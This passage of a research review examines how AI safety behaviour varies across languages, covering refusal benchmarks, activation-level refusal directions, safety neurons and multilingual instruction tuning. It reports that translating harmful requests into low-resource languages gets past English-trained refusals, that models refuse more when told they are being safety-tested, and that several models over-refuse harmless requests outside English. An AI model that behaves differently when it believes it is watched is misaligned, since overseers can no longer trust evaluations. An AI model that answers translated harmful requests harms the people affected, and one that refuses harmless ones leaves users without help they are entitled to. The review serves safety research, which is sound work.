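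GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English requests in MultiJail as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that refuses to answer that request is scored as safe, even though it should answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test how often each model refuses ordinary harmless requests, so they can't distinguish a model that is better at recognising harm in Bengali from one that refuses more requests of every kind in Bengali.

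### Why a wider study reached a different result

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. After translation, requests that a model had handled safely in English drew unsafe responses 21.9% to 44.4% of the time on average, depending on the model. Migone scored the same responses in three ways, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the scoring method.

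This result and the Stanford result can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues compare total failures in each language, while Migone counts only failures on requests that received safe responses in English.

Suppose a model fails on 30 of 100 requests in English and on 20 in Swahili, and 8 of the Swahili failures are on requests it had refused in English. By total failures, the model is safer in Swahili. By Migone's measure, its failure rate in Swahili is 11%, or 8 of the 70 requests it refused in English. The measure can never be negative, so it can't show that a model is safer outside English.

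Migone's measure is better for judging whether English safety carries over, since a refusal in English gives no protection if the same request succeeds in Swahili. To judge whether the model is less safe for Swahili speakers than for English speakers, it is better to compare total failures in each language.

Some of the failures in Migone's measure could also be random. Models often respond differently to the same request, and Zhang and colleagues found that this happens more in low-resource languages. A model that refuses a request in English once might not refuse it the second time. Repeating the requests in English and counting the new failures would show how much of the 21.9% to 44.4% is due to language.

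Results also depend on which languages are tested. Only three of the ten languages in the Stanford study (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) are clearly low-resource, and even these have larger web collections than many of the 78 languages. Migone finds that the risk is concentrated in certain language families. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), which apparently describes an earlier version of Migone's study, reports the worst gaps for Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages and smaller gaps for Indo-European languages, which include Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati and Odia.

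All 78 sets of translations came from commercial machine translation, which is often poor for small languages. Migone acknowledges that the ranking of language families is confounded with how badly the translations degenerate, but reports that the differences between models remain after controlling for this. Welo Data sells multilingual evaluation, so it has an interest in finding a problem. In its version of the analysis, the overall rate of unsafe responses rose outside English by 20 to 25 points in the worst group of models and by less than 6 points in the group that was already unsafe in every language.

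### What counts as a refusal

Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions about a model depending on how they treat unusable answers. In *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to requests about gaining or shifting power, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning appeared to refuse 86% of requests in Swahili and only 8% in English. Nova 2 Lite appeared to refuse 48% in Swahili and 18% in English. The paper left both models out of its comparison of languages because their Swahili was unusable, and including them would have made their inability to write the language look like caution.

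*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a weak model looks safe because it can't do what a harmful request asks. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests in six languages. Some asked for the words of existing songs, which Llama could supply in English but not in Yoruba, because it can't write fluent Yoruba lyrics.

The team then kept only the 75 requests that Llama could attempt in all six languages. Llama gave no unsafe responses in English, but 35 of its 375 responses in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were unsafe (9.3%), with rates between 6.7% and 10.7% in each language. The gap for this model was therefore far smaller than the 79% from 2023. The study tested only one small model, and both translation and judging were automatic.

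The opposite mistake is to treat every response that isn't a refusal as harmful. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini refused 47% of harmful requests in English and 1% in Yoruba, and that Llama 3.3 70B refused none in Yoruba. Some of the responses that weren't refusals may have been rambling rather than harmful, so human raters scored harmfulness and comprehension separately. Shen and colleagues did something similar in 2024 by giving irrelevant responses their own category, which is still a good way to avoid both mistakes.

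### Whether an Indian-centric model keeps its refusals better

There is one useful comparison that includes an Indian-centric model. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave Sarvam-M and three general-purpose models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Their main interest was whether models behave differently when they know that someone is testing them, but they also published refusal rates for ordinary use. The table averages these over the five Indian languages:

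| Model | Harmful requests refused, English | Indian languages | Change | Harmless requests refused, English | Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M 24B | 82.4% | 79.1% | −3.3 points | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | 83.1% | +11.2 points | 1.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.9% | 69.4% | −6.5 points | 2.5% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.9% | 68.4% | −12.5 points | 1.5% | 4.9% |

Sarvam-M's refusal rate fell less than either Qwen model's, and its drop of 3.3 points is small enough to be due to chance. Its rate also varied the least across languages of the four models, from 77% to 82% of harmful requests, while Qwen3's ranged from 64% in Kannada to 81% in English.

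But Gemma refused more harmful requests in Indian languages than in English, and slightly more than Sarvam-M did, so a general-purpose model can do at least as well in these languages as one built for India. The results also can't show that Sarvam-M's Indian training helped. Its developers started from Mistral Small 3.1, which Garg and colleagues did not test, and its steadiness may have come from that model. Sarvam-M is also only one Indian-centric model. *Inspect India Evals* tested its refusals too, but with only five requests, too few to detect differences of this size.

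Gemma refused over 90% of harmful requests in Telugu and Kannada, which raised its average a good deal, but its Telugu score is probably too high. A native Telugu speaker disagreed with the automatic judge on 68 of 320 labels, and in every case the judge had labeled a response a refusal when the model had complied. Without Telugu, Gemma's refusal rate was still 9 percentage points higher in the Indian languages than in English, and the judge agreed well with the native speaker in Kannada.

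#### Telling a model that it is being tested

Garg and colleagues then added a note, in the language of the request, telling the model that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. Refusals of harmful requests rose in all four models and all six languages. The average refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 89.4% in the Indian languages and from 77.8% to 88.3% in English, which removed the small gap between them.

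Notes that did not mention a test also affected refusals. Models refused 4.6 points more often when told that a safety team would review the logs than when told that the logs were for improving the product.

Models aren't normally told that they are taking a safety benchmark, as they were here, but a model might recognise one from the style of its requests. If so, the benchmark would overstate how often the model refuses in everyday use, and it might overstate this more in Hindi or Tamil than in English. This could make a language gap look smaller than it is for ordinary users. The experiment didn't measure how often models recognise a benchmark without being told, and all four models ran without their reasoning modes.

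Sarvam-M responded to the note less selectively than the Qwen models did. With the note, it refused 90% of harmful requests in Indian languages, up from 79%, but it also refused 10.5% of harmless ones, up from 5.4%. Garg and colleagues describe this as general caution.

### Refusing harmless requests

Refusing 90% of harmful requests isn't much of an achievement if the model also refuses ordinary questions. All four models in the table refused harmless requests at least three times as often in Indian languages as in English. Gemma refused 12.5% of harmless requests in Telugu and 14.5% in Kannada, the two languages in which it also refused the most harmful requests. At least part of its apparent safety in those languages therefore comes from refusing more requests of every kind.

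Subtracting the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones is a crude way to correct for this. Gemma's difference is 71 points in English and 76 in the Indian languages, so it still improves. Sarvam-M's difference falls from 81 to 74, and those of the two Qwen models fall by about 14 and 16 points. On this measure, Sarvam-M's position is much the same as before, ahead of both Qwen models and slightly behind Gemma.

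Some of these models' apparent refusals of harmless requests may have been confused answers to badly translated questions. The Indian-language versions of the requests were machine translations, and the judge counted any response without substantive help as a refusal.

Two other studies from October 2026 found that over-refusal varies more between models than a single safety score would suggest. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) used a harder test, made up of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Qwen2.5 7B refused 6.4% of them in English and 13.0% to 23.7% in 11 other languages, while its refusal of unsafe requests stayed about the same. Llama 3.1 8B instead refused fewer unsafe requests outside English. Averaging the two kinds of error could give both models similar scores, although Qwen refuses too many harmless requests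 and Llama refuses too few unsafe ones.

In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers 59 languages, GPT-OSS 20B refused 32% to 45% of harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. More permissive models were more likely to give harmful answers in languages other than English. Only a few models, including Qwen3.5 27B on one of the benchmarks, did well at both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. When the harmful requests were adapted to local culture instead of only translated, Apertus 8B failed more often in all eight languages shown as examples, while the other leading models failed less often in most of them. Translated benchmarks can therefore understate some models' failure rates and overstate others'.

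### Released products

Most of these studies test models through a developer interface or by running them directly. A chatbot app may behave differently because its developer can add web search and separate filters that check users' messages and the model's replies. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the filters PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard cover 17 and 119 languages respectively, but much of their multilingual training data is machine-translated English. These filters may therefore miss the same local expressions that the models do.

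Developers acknowledge that a gap is possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* in 2026. The brief cites emerging evidence that safety training can degrade when people write in languages other than English. It also warns that translating an English test is not enough, because a good test should reflect the institutions and threats in the place where people will use the model.

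A model that can use software tools may refuse a request in words and carry it out anyway, so its actions need checking too. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tested 30 such models on the same scenarios in English and four other languages. With a neutral prompt, unsafe behaviour was significantly more common in Hindi and Spanish than in English. The result did not hold for all the languages and prompts, or in all of the team's checks. When a model did equally well in two languages, it was mostly because it showed no unsafe behaviour in either. This is some evidence of a gap in Hindi, but not of one that affects every model.

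#### An audit in Persian

In March 2026, during the Iran war, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with eight prompts about antisemitism and the war. It used English and Persian and collected 800 responses. According to Israel National News' *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian* (2026), the ADL found that all four chatbots were better at rejecting antisemitic claims in English than in Persian.

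This comparison covers the quality of answers, not refusal rates. One prompt asked whether US behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a derogatory word common in everyday Persian. The Persian responses mostly treated this as a political question and rarely mentioned antisemitism. MultiJail and XSafety would probably miss this kind of failure because the harm comes from a local usage with no common English equivalent.

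Other differences may have less to do with safety training. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English responses and none in its Persian ones. Gemini named the war in English, but in Persian it described a possible future conflict. This suggests the chatbots searched the web less, or not at all, when people wrote in Persian. A model without current sources is more likely to hedge, whatever it learned about antisemitism. If that is the cause, making search work equally well in Persian could improve the answers without new safety training.

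The ADL campaigns on the subjects it tested, and it both chose the prompts and judged the answers. Eight prompts are also too few to estimate how often the chatbots fail in general. But unlike most tests of refusal, the audit examined the products that Persian speakers were using, at a time when many of them had urgent questions.

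## What models' internal activations show about safety across languages

Refusal tests can show that a model answered a harmful request in Bashkir, a language of Russia, but not whether it failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. To distinguish these cases, researchers study the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a response. This requires access to the model's internals, so the evidence comes from open-weight models, most of them released in 2024 with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

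### Refusal as a direction

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. One can think of each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

To find the refusal direction in a language $L$, researchers take a set of harmful requests $H$ and a set of harmless ones $N$, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

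$$r_L = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} a(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer after the model has read request $x$. The result is a vector from the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes this method from Arditi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the direction largely controls refusal in English. A model refuses more when researchers strengthen the direction and less when they suppress it.

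Suppose that activations had only two numbers, the first rising with harm and the second depending on the language. These values are invented:

| | Average harmful request | Average harmless request | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (5, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Thai | (3, 4) | (1, 4) | (2, 0) |

The two arrows point the same way, although the Thai requests are in a different part of the space and the Thai arrow is half as long. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine similarity:

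$$\cos(r_A, r_B) = \frac{r_A \cdot r_B}{\|r_A\|\,\|r_B\|}$$

This is 1 for arrows that point the same way, as here, and 0 for arrows at right angles.

### A shared direction in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues translated English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate. They found that the refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages, and that changing the English direction also changed how often models refused in the others. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well. In Gemma 2 9B, strengthening the English direction reduced compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most languages, but in Yoruba compliance only halved, to 28%.

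Refusal rates differed between languages even though the direction is shared. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models separating harmful requests from harmless ones less cleanly outside English. The example above shows how languages can share a direction and still differ in refusal rates. Suppose that, in both languages, requests vary by up to 1.5 on either side of their group's average and the model refuses whenever the first number is above 3. Harmful English requests range from 3.5 to 6.5, so the model refuses them all. Harmful Thai requests range from 1.5 to 4.5, so the model answers about half of them, and the lowest ones overlap with harmless requests, which range from −0.5 to 2.5.

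To measure separation, the team used the silhouette score. For each request, let $a$ be its average distance from the other requests in its own group and $b$ its average distance from those in the opposite group. Its score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

An average near 1 means two tight groups that are far apart, and an average near 0 means that the groups overlap. The team published these scores for five languages. The table compares them with compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse:

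| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, separation | Compliance | Gemma 2 9B, separation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

English has the best separation in both models, but otherwise the silhouette scores predict behaviour poorly. Llama separated Yoruba requests better than German ones, yet it complied with 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. One likely reason is that the silhouette score counts distance in every direction, including directions that don't affect refusal.

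### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, so Ivanova repeated it with three more languages. On the six-class scale of Joshi and colleagues, Belarusian is in class 3, and Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1. The model was Qwen2.5 14B:

| Language | Compliance | After strengthening the English direction | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
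| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |

Separation and compliance nearly match here. The model separated English requests best and refused them most. It barely separated Tajik or Bashkir requests, and the confidence intervals for both are far below Belarusian's. But this is a correlation across five languages in one model, and the score is sensitive to the set-up. For Yoruba, using requests from the same collection, Wang and colleagues got 0.29 from the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, over three times Ivanova's 0.085.

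The Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one. At the layer used for English, the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one (cosine about −0.01). The Bashkir direction aligned better several layers later, and the Tajik direction several layers earlier. Bashkir and Tajik may therefore have a refusal signal at layers not covered by the standard method.

Ivanova concludes that directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusal in any language. This seems too strong for Tajik, since interfering with the Tajik direction changed the compliance rate by 28 percentage points in English and 47 in Belarusian. Interfering with the Bashkir direction changed it by 1 point in English and 19 in Belarusian, which fits the conclusion better.

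The compliance rates probably overstate how often the model gave harmful help, because Ivanova counted every response that wasn't a refusal as compliance, even a confused answer in Bashkir. In Belarusian, compliance was about 24%, but only 16% of attacks succeeded by a separate measure. The requests were machine translations, which Ivanova checked using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than the three languages themselves. Bashkir was the hardest to check, so some of its poor separation could come from bad translation.

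### Four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case against a universal direction. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the machine translations and wrote a second version of each harmful request with local expressions and references.

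The team calculated how much of the English direction each language retains:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_L \cdot r_{\text{en}}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

In the invented example, Thai retains $(2 \times 4)/(4 \times 4)$, or 50%. The measure falls if the arrows point in different directions, and also if they agree but the second is short. These are the results for three of the models, using the literal translations:

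| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. A negative figure means that harmful requests in that language scored lower on the English direction, on average, than harmless ones. Local wording made little difference to the direction, since the literal and localised versions had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. The main obstacle in these models is therefore probably the language rather than the cultural references.

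Oppong and colleagues also used probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property of a text from a model's activations, in this case whether a request is unsafe. Probes trained on English worked well on English, but they often gave harmful requests in Hausa and Twi a low probability of being unsafe. In Mistral, they gave Swahili requests a fairly high probability, even though the Swahili direction pointed slightly away from the English one. Activations can therefore contain some information about harm even when the directions don't match.

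On average, the models had about a 1% chance of starting with a standard refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" or its local equivalent. This figure differs from a refusal rate because a model can decline in other words or in the wrong language. The geometric results are correlational, since the team did not change any activations to test whether refusals followed. The team also took its main measurements at layer 16 in every model, and Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik suggest that a single layer could miss a signal that appears at other layers.

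### Recognising harm without refusing

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource languages, including Hindi, and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba.

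The team calculated one direction from all ten high-resource languages and scored every request by how far along it the activation lay. It then measured how often a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one in the same language, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was above 85% in most languages and well above chance even in the weakest ones. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. Similarly, the Thai requests in the example that fell between 2.5 and 3 scored higher than any harmless request but were still below the threshold.

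The two studies contradict each other on Amharic in Llama. If the direction works as Aziz and colleagues report, harmful requests should score higher than harmless ones, but Oppong and colleagues found that harmful requests scored lower on average. The choice of layer may explain this, since Aziz and colleagues chose layer 10 for Llama because the direction had the most effect on refusal there. The requests also differed. Aziz and colleagues took harmful and harmless requests from separate English collections, which differ in style and subject as well as in harm, so their direction may partly detect style and subject. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, paired each harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one. They found that harm was still detectable in better-resourced languages, but that detection was close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. In the languages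 with the least data, the failure may therefore be in recognizing harm.

#### An Indian-centric model

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) examines Sarvam-30B in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle layers, the vectors from harmless to harmful requests had a cosine similarity of 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. The English vector was over 1.5 times as long as the Indian-language ones, much as in the Thai example.

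They then compared responses in which the model refused with those in which it complied. The difference appeared mostly in the late layers and was almost at right angles to the harm direction. By this account, recognising harm and producing a refusal are separate steps, and Sarvam-30B's language gap arises after it has recognised the harm. When the researchers strengthened the harm direction in a middle layer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, along with 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals for only about 13% of those harmful requests. The sample was small, and the 95% interval for the 65% figure runs from 50% to 78%.

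Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts, called experts. In the middle layers, the experts most associated with harm in English overlapped a good deal with those for the Indian languages, but in the last layer the overlap was no greater than chance. This could explain why a refusal learnt in English fails in Tamil, but the finding is only a correlation. Even when the request was in an Indian language, the model wrote over 90% of its reasoning in Latin letters, apparently in English, so models that don't reason before answering may behave differently.

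Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, found a similar pattern in three general-purpose models and eight languages, including Hindi. They split the models' activations into thousands of features and selected those that best predicted whether a response was harmful. The languages shared these features most in the middle layers, but the features were most predictive in the late layers. English was the most isolated language, which is a concern for developers who rely on English safety training to carry over to other languages.

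### Safety neurons

Some researchers look for the individual components that matter for refusal, rather than for one direction. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as a single row or column in certain weight matrices. They call it a safety neuron if it has a large effect on how the model processes harmful requests but not ordinary ones. In Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found that under 0.3% of neurons were safety neurons both in English and in another language such as Bengali, Nepali or Thai.

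To test whether these shared neurons affect refusal, the team disabled them and, for comparison, the same number of random neurons. On two sets of harmful requests in languages other than English, disabling the shared neurons raised compliance by 6 to 12 percentage points, while disabling random ones raised it by at most 1.4 points. This supports the idea that part of the refusal mechanism is common to several languages, and it is stronger evidence than a correlation.

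The paper also claims that refusal outside English depends almost entirely on the shared neurons, but its results don't show this. Disabling all of a language's safety neurons, including those not shared with English, raised compliance by 26 to 37 points. Those figures are averages across languages that include English, so the comparison is rough, but neurons specific to one language could still contribute substantially to refusal.

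How much two languages share safety neurons may also depend on how closely they are related. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that safety neurons found in German improved safety in French and Spanish more than neurons found in Chinese did. Perhaps Hindi safety data would help Marathi more than English data would, but the paper did not test Indian languages.

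### What each kind of training should fix

If a model has a working refusal mechanism but does not recognise harm in Thai, making it more willing to refuse is a crude fix. In the invented example, lowering the threshold from 3 to 1.5 would make the model refuse every harmful Thai request, but also about a third of harmless requests in both languages. Better knowledge of Thai would raise the average for harmful Thai requests from 3 towards 5, so at the original threshold the model would refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones.

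If harmful Thai requests do produce a harm signal in the model, but one too weak to trigger a refusal, an easier option is to lower the refusal threshold for Thai alone. With a threshold of 2, the model would refuse about five-sixths of harmful Thai requests, but also about a sixth of harmless ones. A small amount of Thai safety data might lower the threshold in this way, without much new text in the language.

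Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring refusals of harmless requests too. Ivanova's test, in which compliance fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, covered only harmful requests. Strengthening the direction pushes every request towards refusal, so the drop in compliance does not show that the model recognised harm in Bashkir.

Aziz and colleagues built a classifier from the model's own activations and adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. If the classifier labelled a request harmful, they strengthened the refusal direction, and otherwise they suppressed it. Across three models and six languages, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 points to 54.5. The models learnt no new Swahili or Amharic, so they must already have had usable information about harm in those languages.

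Even so, the models answered about a third of the harmful requests. For Gemma, the classifier had wrongly labelled 94% of these answered requests as harmless. For Qwen, it had correctly labelled 68% of them as harmful, and the model answered them even with the direction strengthened. Better recognition alone would not fix those failures in Qwen, which look more like the late-layer problem in Sarvam-30B.

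Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that refusal training in English alone did not work reliably. On one set of harmful requests, English-only safety data cut average compliance from 30% to 7% in Llama 3.1 but raised it from 8% to 43% in Gemma 2. The same data in several languages brought both models below 1%. This fits the idea that the models already had a refusal mechanism but needed help connecting requests in other languages to it.

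These studies did not test the other half of the prediction, that more text in a language would improve recognition and therefore refusal. None of them gave a model further pretraining in a language such as Bashkir and then measured separation and refusal again. Lemofouet and colleagues report that most of the studies they reviewed attribute weak transfer to uneven pretraining. That is plausible for Bashkir or Yoruba, but languages with little pretraining text usually also have little safety data and poor machine translation, and either could produce the same correlation.

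The results suggest that Sarvam-30B already detects most harm in Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, so safety tuning in those languages is the more promising remedy. Odia could be closer to Yoruba than to Hindi, but none of these studies tested it.

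## Training experiments with native-language instructions

The difference between lacking a skill and failing to use it matters for ordinary requests as well as harmful ones. Training on Marathi examples can help a model use the Marathi it has learned, but may not help much if it has learned too little.

### What the training rewards

Instruction tuning works by next-token prediction, like pretraining, except that only the response counts towards the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For an instruction $I$ and a response made up of the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, minimise

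$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_\theta\big(y_t \mid \mathcal{T}(I),\, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\mathcal{T}$ puts the instruction into a fixed template. The loss is low when the model gives every token of the example response a high probability.

Suppose a model gives the first token of a Marathi reply to a Marathi request a probability of only 20%, because it tends to answer in English. That token adds $-\ln 0.2$, or about 1.6, to the loss. Raising the probability to 90% cuts this to about 0.1. Every example in which the reply matches the language of the request trains the model to match them, whatever the language, so a few dozen examples may be enough. But the date of a local battle may appear in one example out of thousands, and learning it does not reduce the loss on the others.

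Instruction tuning also uses far less text than pretraining. *Nanda Family* (Singh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes two Hindi models trained on 65 billion tokens of Hindi in continued pretraining and about 14.5 million tokens of Hindi instruction examples, a ratio of roughly 4,500 to 1.

According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model gains its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and instruction tuning mainly teaches it what form its answers should take. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich, 2023) adds that a small amount of multilingual data also teaches the model which language to answer in.

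### The first experiments

#### Training on native prompts

An early experiment measured the prompt-language drop with and without training on native prompts. Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, started from BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, and mT5, with 13 billion, and tuned both on tasks in 46 languages. They called the results BLOOMZ and mT0. One version of each saw only English prompts, and another also saw machine translations of the prompts into the language of the task. The table gives average accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) and a test of what a pronoun refers to (XWinograd):

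| Model and test | Trained on English prompts: English → native | Drop | Native prompts added: English → native | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, XNLI | 53.0 → 40.4 | 12.6 | 49.0 → 43.9 | 5.1 |
| mT0, XNLI | 48.2 → 45.0 | 3.3 | 51.3 → 46.9 | 4.4 |
| BLOOMZ, XWinograd | 60.1 → 58.5 | 1.6 | 59.2 → 60.1 | −1.0 |
| mT0, XWinograd | 70.5 → 66.9 | 3.6 | 73.2 → 72.3 | 0.9 |

Adding native-language prompts to the training data cut the gap between BLOOMZ's XNLI scores with English and native prompts by more than half. But just over half of that reduction came from a lower score with English prompts, and the score with native prompts rose by only 3.5 points. mT0's XNLI scores rose with both kinds of prompt, but its gap widened because its score with English prompts rose more. The gap alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the training helped only BLOOMZ.

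On two other tests, scores with native-language prompts rose slightly for BLOOMZ and fell slightly for mT0. In all four tests, the models chose among fixed answers, so the results don't show whether the models could write well in the language.

#### How little data is enough

In *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) tested how much non-English data a model needs to answer properly in other languages. They machine-translated 52,000 English examples into eight languages and tuned five families of base model. One setup used only the English examples, and another used a random sample of the same size from all the languages, so both took the same amount of compute.

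Chen, Ji and colleagues tested the models on 50 questions per language. GPT-3.5 graded the answers, and any answer in the wrong language got zero. The English-only models did reasonably well in Spanish and French but very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. The models tuned on the mixed sample did much better in all of these languages. They also beat the models tuned on the full multilingual dataset in Bengali and Norwegian, which were not in the training data. The researchers took this as a warning against overfitting to the training languages.

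Kew and colleagues used much less data. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 English conversations, then replaced 200 of these at a time with conversations in another language. Adding one language greatly improved the answers in most of the 16 languages they tested, including some not in the tuning data. Adding a second improved them slightly more, and adding further languages made almost no difference.

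The exceptions were Hindi, Greek and Icelandic, which were scarce in Llama 2's pretraining data. Its answers in these languages passed an automatic language check, but most were nonsense. The 70-billion-parameter version did better in them, though still poorly. This is some of the clearest evidence that instruction tuning can't make up for missing pretraining, at least when the tuning data contains nothing in that language. The tuning also made little difference to multiple-choice test scores in any language, presumably because these tests don't require the model to choose a language to reply in.

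Kew and colleagues also compared English and native-language prompts and found nearly the opposite of BHRAM-IL's result. Llama 2 did better with native-language prompts at simplifying sentences and usually at finding answers in a passage. Native-language prompts likely helped with sentence simplification because the prompt did not specify a reply language and the scoring penalised replies in the wrong one. In BHRAM-IL, every prompt included an instruction to reply in the language of the question. The drop in performance from changing the prompt language therefore depends partly on how explicit the instruction is.

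#### Forty examples in eleven languages

Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) used even less data in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*. They tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages, on 4,640 examples. When they replaced 40 of the English examples with translations into 11 languages, including Hindi (three or four examples per language), the model improved substantially in those languages. When they left half the languages out of the tuning data, the model also improved in the omitted languages.

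To score the new model in each language, they tuned a reference model on the full dataset in that language and had a larger PaLM 2 model compare the two models' answers. A score of 50 in Hindi means that the new model is as good in Hindi as the model tuned entirely on Hindi. The experiment shows that 40 examples can provide most of the benefit of thousands, but both models may still perform far worse in other languages than in English.

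#### The right language, but more mistakes

Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, separated the language of an answer from its quality. They tuned Llama 2 on 15,000 English examples, with and without machine translations into French, Portuguese and Russian. Fluent speakers then scored the answers from 0 to 2. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter version:

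| Tuning data | Language of the test | Right language | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | English | 2.00 | 1.77 | 1.80 |
| English only | The other three | 1.87 | 1.35 | 1.46 |
| English and translations | The other three | 1.96 | 1.09 | 1.24 |

The translated data made the model more likely to answer in the right language, but its answers got less helpful and less accurate. Human raters scored answers to only 30 instructions per language, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but GPT-3.5 also gave lower scores on a larger set. Chirkova and Nikoulina conclude more cautiously that none of their changes to the model or its data improved factual accuracy.

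They also found that English-only tuning rarely led to answers in the wrong language, contrary to what Chen, Ji and colleagues found. They attribute this to a carefully chosen learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the parameters. At ten times the best rate, the model overfitted to English and began mixing languages. Some of the benefit that other researchers found from multilingual data may therefore have come from making up for a poorly chosen learning rate.

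### Do the results hold for newer models?

The base models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most handled languages other than English much worse than current models do. Later work supports, with some qualifications, the finding that small amounts of data produce large gains.

*Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) supports being selective about which languages to include in instruction tuning. The developers of Salamandra, a model mainly for Catalan, Spanish and English, tried tuning it on all the open data they could find for every pretraining language. They dropped the idea because results in the three main languages got worse, although data in closely related Iberian languages helped. They lacked the capacity to check so much data, and low-quality data may have caused the decline.

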